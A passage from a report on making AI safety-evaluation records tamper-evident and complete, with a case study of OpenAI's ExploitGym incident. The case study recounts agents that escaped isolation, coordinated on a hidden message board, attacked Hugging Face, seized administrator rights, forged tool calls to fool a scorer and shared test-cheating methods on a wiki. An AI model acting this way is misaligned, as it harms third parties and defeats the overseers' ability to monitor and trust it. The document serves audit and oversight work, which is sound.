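| Model server | Exact prompts, replies and full reasoning | The developer's staff, and the cloud operator with more effort |
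| Separate collector | Whatever reaches it | Whoever runs it, and whoever controls its feed |

Two parties can also record the same exchange. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an audit in which the auditor's AI agent questions the audited party's agent, and each agent keeps and signs a running hash of the questions and answers. An outside evaluator and a developer could do this with ordinary prompts and replies, and swap signed hashes after each run. Neither could then change its copy without contradicting a hash the other holds. A developer that keeps the model's reasoning secret could send a hash of the reasoning with each reply and reveal the text later if the auditor needs it.

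For outside evaluations, double recording probably gives the most protection for the effort, since it needs no special hardware and no access to the developer's internal systems. It gives much less protection when the developer's own staff run the test, because the same company then holds both copies. A collector run by a different team at the company would still protect the records from the model and from a single dishonest engineer, but not from the company's leadership.

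### What each record should contain

A transcript alone seldom shows what somebody tested. Each record also needs the fields below.

| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | Nobody can tell two attempts at a task from one attempt copied twice |
| Checkpoint hash | "The new model" could mean any of several weeks' checkpoints |
| Prompts as sent, including hidden instructions | An extra line telling the model to be careful goes unnoticed |
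| Settings: harness version, tools, budget, safeguards | Nobody can interpret or repeat the score |
| Scorer version and original verdict | A later regrading looks like the first result |
| Start and end times, and whose clock supplied them | Nobody can match the record to server or billing logs |
| Errors | A crash looks like a refusal |
| Restarts, with the identifier of the earlier run | A bad first attempt disappears behind a better second one |

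Evaluators are especially likely to neglect errors and restarts, because they seem routine. Suppose the server times out in 15 of 200 requests for help with a cyberattack. If the harness records only whether the model gave dangerous help, those 15 count as safe behaviour even though the model never answered them.

Existing formats cover some of these fields. Kainan and Hershman's format requires the session identifier, the harness name and version, and a timed list of events. It also has separate optional fields for the model the user requested and the model that answered, which would expose a server that sent requests to a different model. An auditor of a safety test should require both, although leaving them optional is reasonable for a software company that may not know which model its supplier used.

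The original test question is also worth keeping alongside the prompt the model received, because harnesses trim and reformat text. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a similar record for grant applications, with separate hashes of the applicant's original file, the cleaned-up version, the complete input to the model, and the output. An auditor can then find the step at which a change entered.

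*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) is about when logging software may confirm that it has durably saved a record. An evaluation recorder should save a "run started" record and receive that confirmation before the harness sends the first prompt. Otherwise a crash could erase every trace of the run.

### Building the seal

Each evaluation transcript and its fields form one record, which the recorder hashes as soon as the run ends. Writing the same fields in a different order would change the hash, so the evaluator and auditor should agree on a fixed file format beforehand.

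With a separate hash for each record, an auditor can detect an edit to any of them. But someone could still delete a record together with its hash, or rearrange the list. A hash chain exposes both changes by including the previous hash in each new one:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || record_i)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, record_i is the record at position i, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. Each hash now depends on every record before it, so if someone deletes record 700, the hashes from that point on no longer match. The last value, h_1300, fixes the content and order of all 1,300 records in 32 bytes. The evaluator can also send the auditor the latest hash at any time during testing.

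A random number that the auditor sends on the morning of the test works well as the chain's starting value, h_0. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that proving something happened after a given moment requires information that nobody could have predicted before that moment. The auditor's number proves that nobody built the chain before that morning, although someone could still have fed an old transcript into it.

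A chain is awkward when the auditor wants to check only one record. To connect transcript 5 with h_1300, the auditor would need all 1,295 records after it, and the developer may have good reason to withhold some of them, such as those containing instructions for making a pathogen. With a Merkle tree, the auditor doesn't need those records. The program hashes the 1,300 chain values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the root.

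To prove that transcript 5 belongs to the tree, the evaluator supplies the transcript, the chain value before it, and the neighbouring hash at each level. The auditor recomputes the path upwards and checks that it ends at the same root. Ten levels can hold only 1,024 records and eleven can hold 2,048, so the proof needs at most 11 neighbouring hashes of 32 bytes each, or 352 bytes in total.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) shows how much space this saves. For a log of 80 million events, the prototype needed 3 KB to prove that one event was present, while a plain hash chain might need 800 MB. For 1,300 transcripts, saving space matters less than being able to check one transcript without seeing the others.

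Crosby and Wallach also assumed that the party keeping the log was untrustworthy, which suits AI evaluation. In their design, auditors ask that party for a second type of proof, now usually called a consistency proof, which shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older version, unchanged and in the same order. If the evaluator gives the auditor a root on Monday after 800 transcripts and another on Friday after 1,300, a proof of at most 12 hashes shows that the first 800 haven't changed since Monday.

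The evaluator then signs the root together with the number of records. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows whose key signed the records, so the private key must be kept where the model, and preferably the staff running the test, cannot use it. Some chips can also sign records themselves. Kainan and Hershman warn that a valid signature does not show that the contents are true or complete. It doesn't prove the date either, because the signer can set the computer's clock to any day.

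The evaluator can use a timestamping authority to date the signed root. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, defines the usual method. The evaluator sends a hash of the signed root, and the authority adds the time and a unique serial number, signs all three and sends them back. The authority never sees a transcript. If the authority is honest, its reply proves that the root existed by that time.

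That condition had worried Haber and Stornetta ten years earlier. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), they wanted a digital equivalent of a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. A dishonest authority could help a customer backdate a document, so they proposed linking the time-stamp certificates, with each one containing information from the one before. To backdate a document, the authority would then have to fit it into a sequence of certificates that other customers already held. RFC 3161 does not require these links, so an evaluator who uses it should also give the root to someone else.

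The last and easiest step is to give the root to an outsider, which the evaluator can do by emailing it to the auditor. A company called Surety has kept a hash chain running since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), which shows one of Surety's hashes printed in the *New York Times* in 2018. Rewriting that chain would require changing copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

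It's better to give the root to more than one outsider and have them compare what they received. Otherwise, a developer could send one root to its auditor and a different one to a regulator, and each would find that the records it receives match the root it was given. The same weakness exists in Certificate Transparency, a system that records website security certificates in public logs so that a site's owner can notice one that was issued wrongly. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe a Merkle tree that is essentially Crosby and Wallach's, and acknowledge that a misbehaving log could show different versions to different people.

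Bayer and colleagues suggested combining a chain with a tree in 1992. A company could chain its own accounting records to keep them in exact order, and send a summary to a service that builds trees for many customers. Most new systems for AI logs combine the same parts. *NovaFabric* (2026), for instance, seals the complete record of an AI agent's session with a signature, an RFC 3161 timestamp and a Merkle tree.

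### The cost of hashing a large model

A checkpoint with a trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Hashing it at 1 gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes. Repeating this for each of the 1,300 runs would take 30 days, so the evaluator should hash the checkpoint once and copy the result into every record. Developers can also have 20 machines each hash a twentieth of the weights and join the results with a Merkle tree, which cuts the time to under two minutes.

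Evidence may have to last longer than the hash function or signing key that protects it, so the auditor must renew its timestamp with a newer method before the old one fails. Each renewal must stamp the document and the old certificate together, which requires the full evidence file. Haber and Stornetta had proposed stamping only the old certificate, but a year later Bayer and colleagues pointed out a flaw. If someone learns to make two documents with the same hash, the old certificate will fit both, and renewing it will not show which document was the original.

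### Why short records need a salt

Someone who has only a hash can't feasibly guess the long transcript behind it, but can easily guess a record that contains only "refused" or "complied". A whole-number score from 0 to 100 takes at most 101 guesses.

The problem can arise during an ordinary membership proof, because the proof may include a hash of the next record in the chain. An auditor allowed to see run 411 but not run 412 could then test guesses about run 412 against that hash. Adding a salt, a long random number, to each record before hashing it prevents this. With a 256-bit salt, the auditor would have to guess the salt as well as the record's contents, which is impossible in practice.

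Every record needs its own salt, because a shared salt would stop protecting the other records once the evaluator revealed the first one. The evaluator has to store the salts safely, because without the salt nobody can show that a record matches its hash. A salt doesn't let the evaluator change the record later, because that would require finding a different combination of salt and record with the same hash.

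Encrypting a record does not fully protect its contents if the hash covers the unencrypted text. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) encrypts each event's contents with a separate key, so an operator can reveal three events out of a thousand and keep the rest private. But the record that accompanies each event contains a hash of the event's unencrypted contents. Anyone who has that record could test guesses about a short event by hashing them, unless the event includes something random.

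### Rewriting the whole chain

A developer that holds all 1,300 records can change number 412, recompute the 889 chain hashes from there to the end, build a new tree and sign the new root. A computer can do this in seconds, and the result is as consistent as the original. An auditor can detect the change only by checking the records against a root or timestamp that left the company before the change.

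Two systems from 2026 illustrate the difference an outside copy makes. AuditWeave, a free Python library by Vimal Nakrani, has no outside copy. It records AI-assisted work as six types of event: source documents, retrievals, data transformations, model outputs, decisions, and human approvals. Each event links to the ones it relied on, so a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to its evidence. A SHA-256 chain connects all the events in order.

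In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) found that recording took 22.42 microseconds per event. At that rate, recording 1,300 transcripts with 200 events each would take about six seconds, so recording time is not a good reason to leave out the chain. Checking 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

Nakrani also edited, deleted, inserted or swapped events in 2,000 trials, and AuditWeave detected every change. As Nakrani says, this tests whether the code works, because the result follows from the design of the chain. Anyone who understood the system would also recompute the hashes after changing an event, but the simulated tamperer did not. Nakrani states that AuditWeave alone cannot stop someone who controls the storage from recomputing the chain, and leaves publishing the final hash externally to future work.

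Agent Flight Recorder does include this step. It groups events into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each one, and writes a hash covering that batch and all earlier ones to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Each event has eight fields:

- the action that the model proposed
- the safety rules that the software checked
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
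- its effects
- the information that the agent relied on
- the versions of the code
- the agent that delegated the task, if any

Fixed fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search for safety checks in a plain log returned 79 matches, of which only one was correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that some of this advantage comes from the search tool.

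They deliberately leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between providers, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. That may suit a dispute over a deleted database, but it would be a poor choice for a safety evaluation. The signs that GPT-5.5 suspected a test appeared in its reasoning, and a log of its actions would not have included them.

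Bindschaedler and colleagues tested four kinds of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, adding one protection at a time.

| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

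The chain missed changes to the final event because, in this design, each event stores the hash of the one before it, and nothing comes after the last. An evaluator can make such changes detectable by storing the final event's hash outside the log. In the bottom row, which is more important, each version of the history was consistent, so neither the chain nor the tree could show that another version existed. The results in the middle column also depend on the tamperer leaving the stored tree alone, which a developer rewriting its own records would not do.

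The blockchain itself is probably unnecessary for most AI evaluations. Its main advantage is that the parties need not agree in advance on whom to trust. Where they already agree, Bindschaedler and colleagues say, a timestamping authority or a public log may be cheaper and simpler. A developer usually knows who its auditor is before testing begins, so the two can agree on this in advance. Cost is not much of an obstacle to using a blockchain, though. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that recording 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network, or about $7 a batch, and $2.30 in total on a cheaper network built on top of it.

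The developer can still change any record not yet covered by a root it has sent, whichever outsider receives the root. At one event per second, sending a root for every batch of 100 events leaves about 100 seconds for tampering, and sending one at the end of the working day leaves several hours. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that an operator might delay a root on purpose, so somebody needs to watch for late ones. They also note that a root is useless if the records disappear. An auditor holding only the 32-byte root would know that a log had existed but could not read it, so a second organisation should keep a full, encrypted copy.

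### A false record, sealed promptly

None of these measures helps if the record was already false when the software hashed it. If a developer secretly swaps in a better-behaved checkpoint, as in the comparison with Sochi, the evidence will be false even if the evaluator's harness adds each answer to the chain within a second, sends the root to the auditor that afternoon, and gets every hash, signature and timestamp right.

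Sealing a record does not show that it was accurate when it was captured. Nakrani assumes honest recording at the time of capture. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious user could insert garbage into a log, and promise only that nobody can hide or change it later without detection. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that once an attacker has full control of the machine, nobody can rely on new entries. A timestamp may make a false record more persuasive, because people who see a precise time and a long hash may assume that someone has checked the contents.

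Sealing works best before anyone knows which records will be embarrassing. Haber and Stornetta called documents in this state "tamper-unpredictable". They gave the example of a company that timestamps all its documents every day, so that by the time one turns out to be incriminating, it is too late to change it.

Evaluators can seal the transcripts before anyone scores them. If an engineer later learns that run 412 crossed the danger threshold, the transcript's hash will already be outside the organization, so any change to the transcript would be detectable. The scores can go into a second sealed batch that refers to the first, so that a change to the scoring rules cannot hide a change to the transcripts.

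Sealing the transcripts as they are produced protects them from people who want to alter them after reading the results, but not from software that recognises a dangerous answer and replaces it before the recorder receives it. To catch such a replacement, an auditor needs a record from closer to the model, or a rerun on a server that the developer cannot adjust for the test.

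## Checking that nothing was left out

A seal protects only the records it is applied to. If a developer runs a test 40 times and hands over 12 sealed records, a hash chain will reveal the missing 28 only if all 40 runs were entered in it. A developer can hide early runs by doing them on another server with the recorder off and starting the chain once the results look good.

To find omissions, the auditor needs a separate list of what the evidence file should contain, preferably one the developer could not edit. Getting this list is usually harder than comparing it with the file.

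### Reporting the best of many runs

A developer that can rerun a test until one batch comes out clean can also rerun it until the total score falls below a limit. Suppose a hacking test has 100 tasks, and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves 15 or more. A model with a 20% chance of solving each task will solve 20 on average, but by chance it will solve 14 or fewer in about 8% of full runs. The developer has a 57% chance of getting at least one score below the limit in ten runs, and an 81% chance in twenty.

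This calculation treats every task as equally hard. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the total varies less by chance from one run to the next. But developers often change the prompt, the tools or the token budget between runs, and each change gives them another result to choose from. They can also choose among checkpoints, scorers and rules for excluding crashed runs.

A developer would want to report the highest score when advertising its model's coding ability and the lowest when arguing that the model can't hack. Reporting the highest isn't always misleading, because a real attacker can try again, and a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. For a dangerous ability, counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts works may be the more honest method. The auditor needs to know how many attempts there were and whether the evaluator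 chose the rule for combining them before or after seeing the results.

### Registering and numbering the runs

Medical journals had the same problem with drug trials, since companies could publish the successes and leave the rest unpublished. In 2005 a group of leading journals began to require researchers to register trials publicly before enrolling patients. A trial with a disappointing result would then be on record even if nobody published it.

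An evaluator can register AI tests by sending the auditor an entry before each batch of runs starts. The entry should name the checkpoint, the test and the settings, and state how many attempts the evaluator plans, how it will score them and when it may discard or restart one. If the prompts are secret, the evaluator can send a hash of the entry and reveal the text later. For every registered run, the evaluator must eventually provide a transcript or explain why there isn't one.

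Engineers also need to run tests to check that the harness works, so a rule forbidding this would not last. It's more practical to let them label a run "debugging" before it starts, keep its transcript like any other, and let the auditor read some of these transcripts. An auditor should be suspicious if the debugging runs used the full set of tasks and the final checkpoint.

Each run also needs a number. A counter issues the next whole number whenever a run starts, so a file that goes from 411 to 413 is clearly missing a run. The counter does this before the first prompt, so even a run that crashes immediately, or that somebody stops after a bad start, uses up a number.

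Checking the file's numbering for gaps can't reveal records missing from the end. If the file stops at 1,300 but the counter had reached 1,340, nothing in the file looks wrong, so the auditor must get the final number from the counter itself. Ordinary database counters are a poor choice because many skip a number when an operation fails. The auditor would then find many gaps where nothing was left out, and might stop asking about them.

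The main weakness of registering and numbering runs is that neither covers runs made outside the system. A developer can try five versions of a test in private, register the one that came out well, and then repeat it following every rule. The auditor can find the private runs only through records kept for other purposes.

### Comparing the file with other records

Running a large model leaves records in systems unrelated to safety testing. A job scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, logs what it started and when. Cloud operators bill for machine hours, and model servers count tokens for billing.

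| Record | Who keeps it | What it can expose | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | The developer | Jobs that started but have no transcript | The developer can edit it, and may use several schedulers |
| Compute bill | The cloud operator | Machine hours that no listed run explains | It gives totals, and doesn't exist if the developer owns the machines |
| Token count | The developer's model server | More use of the model than the transcripts account for | Tests may share an account with other work |
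| Logs of outside services | Whoever runs the service | Contact that no transcript mentions | Isolated tests leave no such logs |

Suppose the 1,300 transcripts in a file contain 2.6 billion tokens, an average of 2 million each, but the server recorded 3.1 billion for the evaluation account. The missing 500 million tokens would be enough for 250 average runs. There may be an innocent reason, such as retries, crashed runs or an AI scorer that used the same account. The auditor should ask the developer to list the specific jobs that used the missing tokens, because a general explanation such as "overhead" could include omitted runs.

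Totals are much less useful for short tests. Two hundred questions with 1,000 tokens each come to 200,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of one percent of the total above. A developer could run that test fifty times without visibly changing the bill. Session counts would be more revealing than token counts, and both are easier to interpret if safety tests have their own account.

The direction of the comparison also matters. To check for invented sales, financial auditors start from a company's accounts and look for the delivery note behind each sale. To check for omitted sales, they start from the delivery notes and look for each one in the accounts. For AI tests, tracing a transcript back to a scheduler entry helps show that the run took place. To find missing runs, the auditor must start from the scheduler and look for each job in the file. An auditor who starts only from the file could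 check every item in it without discovering that other runs were left out.

### How many items to trace

If the list and the file use the same run numbers, a computer can match every item in seconds, so there is no reason to take a sample. Sampling is for cases where each match takes work, such as when someone has to search long transcripts for one event.

Let p be the share of items on the full list that are missing from the file. If the auditor picks one item at random, the chance that it is in the file is 1 − p. The chance that n random picks are all in the file is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of catching at least one missing item is

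1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of the items are missing and the auditor picks 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is 99.4%, since 0.95^100 is about 0.006. This calculation assumes the auditor could pick the same item twice. Avoiding repeats improves the odds, but only slightly on a long list.

| Share missing | 50 picks | 100 picks | 300 picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
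| 1% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |

The same formula shows what an auditor can conclude when none of 100 sampled items is missing. Setting (1 − p)^100 equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. If 3% or more of all the items were missing, the chance of a clean sample would be less than one in twenty, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the missing share is below about 3%. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of items sampled gives the approximate limit.

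Three percent of 1,300 runs is 39 runs, and the two in which the model did something alarming could easily be among those missing. Sampling can show that a file is broadly complete, but it is likely to miss a few carefully chosen omissions. An auditor worried about those should also check every run of the kinds most likely to go missing, such as runs that ended early or that someone restarted.

This works only if the auditor draws the sample from a list that the developer cannot remove entries from. If the developer removes 28 runs from both the list and the file, the two will still match and the formula will give a falsely reassuring result. The auditor should also choose the sample only after receiving both the list and the file, since a developer that knows the sample in advance can make sure those items are in the file.

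### OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents must break into software through a specified flaw. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to leave messages in a shared software repository. About 1,200 of them used this improvised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR.

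*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 26, 2026) describes what the investigators received from OpenAI and how they tried to find out what was missing. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data, which OpenAI's staff would select and supply.

OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days and ended up hosting three visits, with six days on site in total.

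| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | Result of the completeness check |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | None yet |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | Roughly 30% of agent activity, on OpenAI's later estimate |
| August 15–16 | 1,196 more, partly overlapping, for about 1,300 in total | A bit over 90% of activity on the message board |

OpenAI's staff had found the original 285 or so runs by searching for keywords linked to steps of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address or the vulnerabilities the agents had used. Keyword searching is a reasonable way to begin investigating an attack, but a bad way to build a complete file because it can miss runs that don't resemble what the searcher already knows about.

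On August 3, after the July visit, the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data. They said they were also willing to continue with the data they had if they could state the limitations clearly. OpenAI chose the existing data, on the grounds that assembling the full set would take substantial extra time.

During the next visit, the investigators checked how much was missing from the transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the message board, leaving out file fragments, and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six of the fifteen. It then sampled 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. Allowing for matches the search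 had missed, it estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

The investigators would have had trouble seeing this from the transcripts alone. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so there was already more text than they could read, and a reader couldn't learn from one agent's transcript how many other agents were missing from the set. They found out by tracing from the message board, which was a separate record, into the transcripts.

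For the August 15 visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It searched ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 for the message board's address and supplied all 1,196 matches, 1,074 from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone with access can repeat the search, and it doesn't require judging which runs look suspicious. It still wasn't exhaustive, because about 100 of the original transcripts were not among the matches. They may have fallen outside the dates or lost the part that mentioned the address.

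The investigators then repeated their test with 100 new messages. They found the exact action that had written the message in 93 cases. In six more, they believed they had the right agent, but the action was missing or they could not find it. They could not trace the last message. (The report's breakdown lists seven partial matches, so its rows add up to 101, probably because one was counted twice.) Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it.

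Those estimates are reasonable but not very precise, because they come from only 100 messages. One untraced message in 100 is consistent with a true missing share of up to about 4.7%, at 95% confidence, which only just supports a figure above 95% for the agents. For individual actions, 93 out of 100 is consistent with a true share between about 86% and 97%. A few hundred more messages would have narrowed both ranges.

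Much of the missing activity was lost when the software containers in which the agents worked were reset, which deleted recent parts of their transcripts. Using a separate method, the investigators estimated that resets had removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board, which fits the sampling result. Some transcripts also appeared to stop early. A large fraction of the agents ended at almost the same moment around the start of July 12, in two batches that had started at different times, and the investigators never learned why.

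### Could anyone have trimmed the message board?

The message board was especially useful as a list because the agents wrote the messages for each other, and OpenAI's staff had not selected them for the investigators. But OpenAI supplied the investigators' copy, and some of the agents might have been able to change the original.

OpenAI said it had copied the board on July 20, and the latest entries dated from July 19. By then, agents had gained administrator rights on the cluster that hosted the board, which would have made it fairly easy to edit or delete messages. The investigators had no transcripts from July 19, so they could not check whether any agent had done so. In the transcripts they had, agents sometimes tried to delete messages, but the investigators saw no attempt succeed. They thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the copy, but could not rule it out.

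Deleted messages could not be sampled, so the coverage estimates apply only to the messages that survived in this copy. If an agent's messages had been missing from the board and its transcript missing from the set, the test would not have detected the omission. OpenAI estimated that the copy held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the repository, which the investigators found plausible but did not look into closely. Agents had also exchanged files in other places, including Hugging Face itself.

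The response to the attack may also have destroyed some evidence. According to OpenAI's technical report, in the first hours of July 20 its staff disabled 311 repositories agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created. They also wiped and reinstalled machines they knew the agents had compromised. Stopping an active intruder has to come first, but reinstalling a machine destroys any traces nobody has copied. On July 5, after an earlier break-in, OpenAI had taken the repository offline and preserved its storage, which is closer to what a forensic examiner would do. If OpenAI had also sent an outsider a hash of the board every night, the investigators could have checked whether old messages had changed by July 20.

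Hugging Face's logs would have been a better list to sample from for the attack itself, because OpenAI never controlled them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. An auditor could sample 100 of those actions and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. Some would be hard to match because agents had sent traffic through other people's servers, but a message deleted on OpenAI's side would not change the sample.

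The two companies compared some of their records. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack, and that OpenAI's server name and the same outside account had appeared in its own investigation. These matches are strong evidence that both companies were looking at the same event, but they don't establish that either had found all of it.

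### What the investigators took on trust

OpenAI assured the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but they had no sealed original to compare the transcripts with, so they had to rely on OpenAI's word for this part of the file. A skilled edit to a transcript several million tokens long would be very hard to notice.

The investigators could check the dates more thoroughly. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators worked them out from moments when an agent saw the real time, for instance after checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times of the actions in between.

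To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and tried to predict them. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, though the worst was off by around nine hours. This is an easy test because known times tend to cluster, so the investigators also asked OpenAI to retrieve the exact times of 20 actions, ten with known times and ten that fell between known times. The known times were right to within seconds and the estimates to within minutes.

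An auditor could also check scores or settings with little effort by choosing a few items and asking the holder of the originals for them. All ten estimates checked here were good, but the sample was small. By the formula above, about a quarter of all such estimates could still be badly wrong, and the investigators warned that some could be off by hours. OpenAI also supplied the exact times, so the check tested the investigators' method but not OpenAI's clocks.

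A complete set of genuine files can also contain false entries. Agents had left spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of these transcripts (about 7%). The agents said they were trying to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler forgeries and found none, but acknowledged that a good enough forgery might leave no sign in the transcript.

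The investigators learned of these falsified records only on the August 15 visit, when they had the larger set and ran a new search aimed at tampering. Their earlier search for deception had missed the records, so they could not have warned readers about them in the drafts they wrote after the first two visits.

### Reading the file with a model from the incident

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used roughly $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack and ran around 5% of the agents involved.

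These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make the deception clear. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

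An auditor can receive nearly all the evidence and still not read all of it. Wijk and colleagues noticed no cases of Sol lying to them, but they were not confident they would have caught it, and they had little time to check. They searched the full set of transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, and for several of these they could not read much of what the search returned.

The completeness test itself relied on Sol, since an analysis agent did the tracing. If the agent misses a match, the file looks less complete than it is. This had already happened in early August, when the investigators found three authors and OpenAI found six. A false match is more dangerous because it makes the file look more complete than it is. An auditor could measure both errors by hiding a few transcripts from the agent and checking whether it reports their messages as missing. Having another company's model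 repeat the work would also help, but the developer would have to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

### A nearly complete answer to a narrow question

OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, and almost all the evidence came from July 7 onwards. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions to investigate about the attack. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. They also did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

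Shortly before this investigation began, METR published its view of what such an investigation needs. The Decoder summarises the access METR asked for, which is a useful standard for comparison.

| What METR said investigators need | What they got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
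| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, since training was outside the scope |

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several critics who thought this was far too little. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said the terms made a truly independent investigation impossible, and compared it to a plane crash inquiry held after somebody had destroyed the wreckage. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups like METR depend on OpenAI for future access, and wanted dozens of independent people to investigate, with as much time as they needed.

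The investigators were much more positive. They praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions openly during a busy period, supplying more data on request and inviting them back, and they called the exercise an excellent precedent. They also conceded at least part of Krueger's point. They said they had worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

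The plane crash comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of the transcripts survived and OpenAI eventually handed them over. OpenAI also paid for much of the analysis that exposed the gaps in its earlier selection. But while it allowed six days instead of two and provided 1,300 transcripts instead of 80, it kept the period and the questions much the same, so more visits on those terms would only have improved the account of the same week.

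Within two weeks of the report, much more activity from outside that week had come to light. OpenAI's agents had also spent about two months using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, to share ways of cheating on tests. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Nolan recounts that a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective had identified more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, and that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) then reported further traces: close to 30 edits on a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, and a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that showed agents requesting one address tens of thousands of times.

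None of this contradicts the coverage estimates, which were about one message board in one week in July. The transcripts were close to complete as evidence about the agents on that board, but they left out much of what an auditor would need to estimate how often OpenAI's agents behaved this way. Before measuring whether a file is complete, an auditor should write down the claim the file is supposed to support and check that the dates and search terms cover all of it.

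The people who found the wiki edits didn't need OpenAI's permission, because the records belonged to the websites. Auditors can search for such traces too, but only when agents have reached the internet. A properly isolated test leaves no records outside the developer's systems, except perhaps a cloud operator's billing record.

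## Linking the tested checkpoint to the model in use

An intact, complete evidence file can still describe a model that no customer uses, because developers often keep training, compressing and adjusting a model after testing it, both before and after release. The auditor therefore needs binding, a checkable link between a test result and the exact model and settings that produced it. The auditor also needs a way to compare that model with the one now in service.

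### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. But Meta had earned that score with a different variant, tuned to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) describes the variant's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted. The standard version later ranked 32nd, although The Decoder cautions that score differences between models are often marginal.

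The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. He also reproduces Meta's launch announcement, which did attribute the score to "an experimental chat version".

The published comparisons were genuine, but they tested a different model. LMArena measures which responses people prefer, not safety, but a developer could tune a test variant to refuse dangerous requests in the same way.

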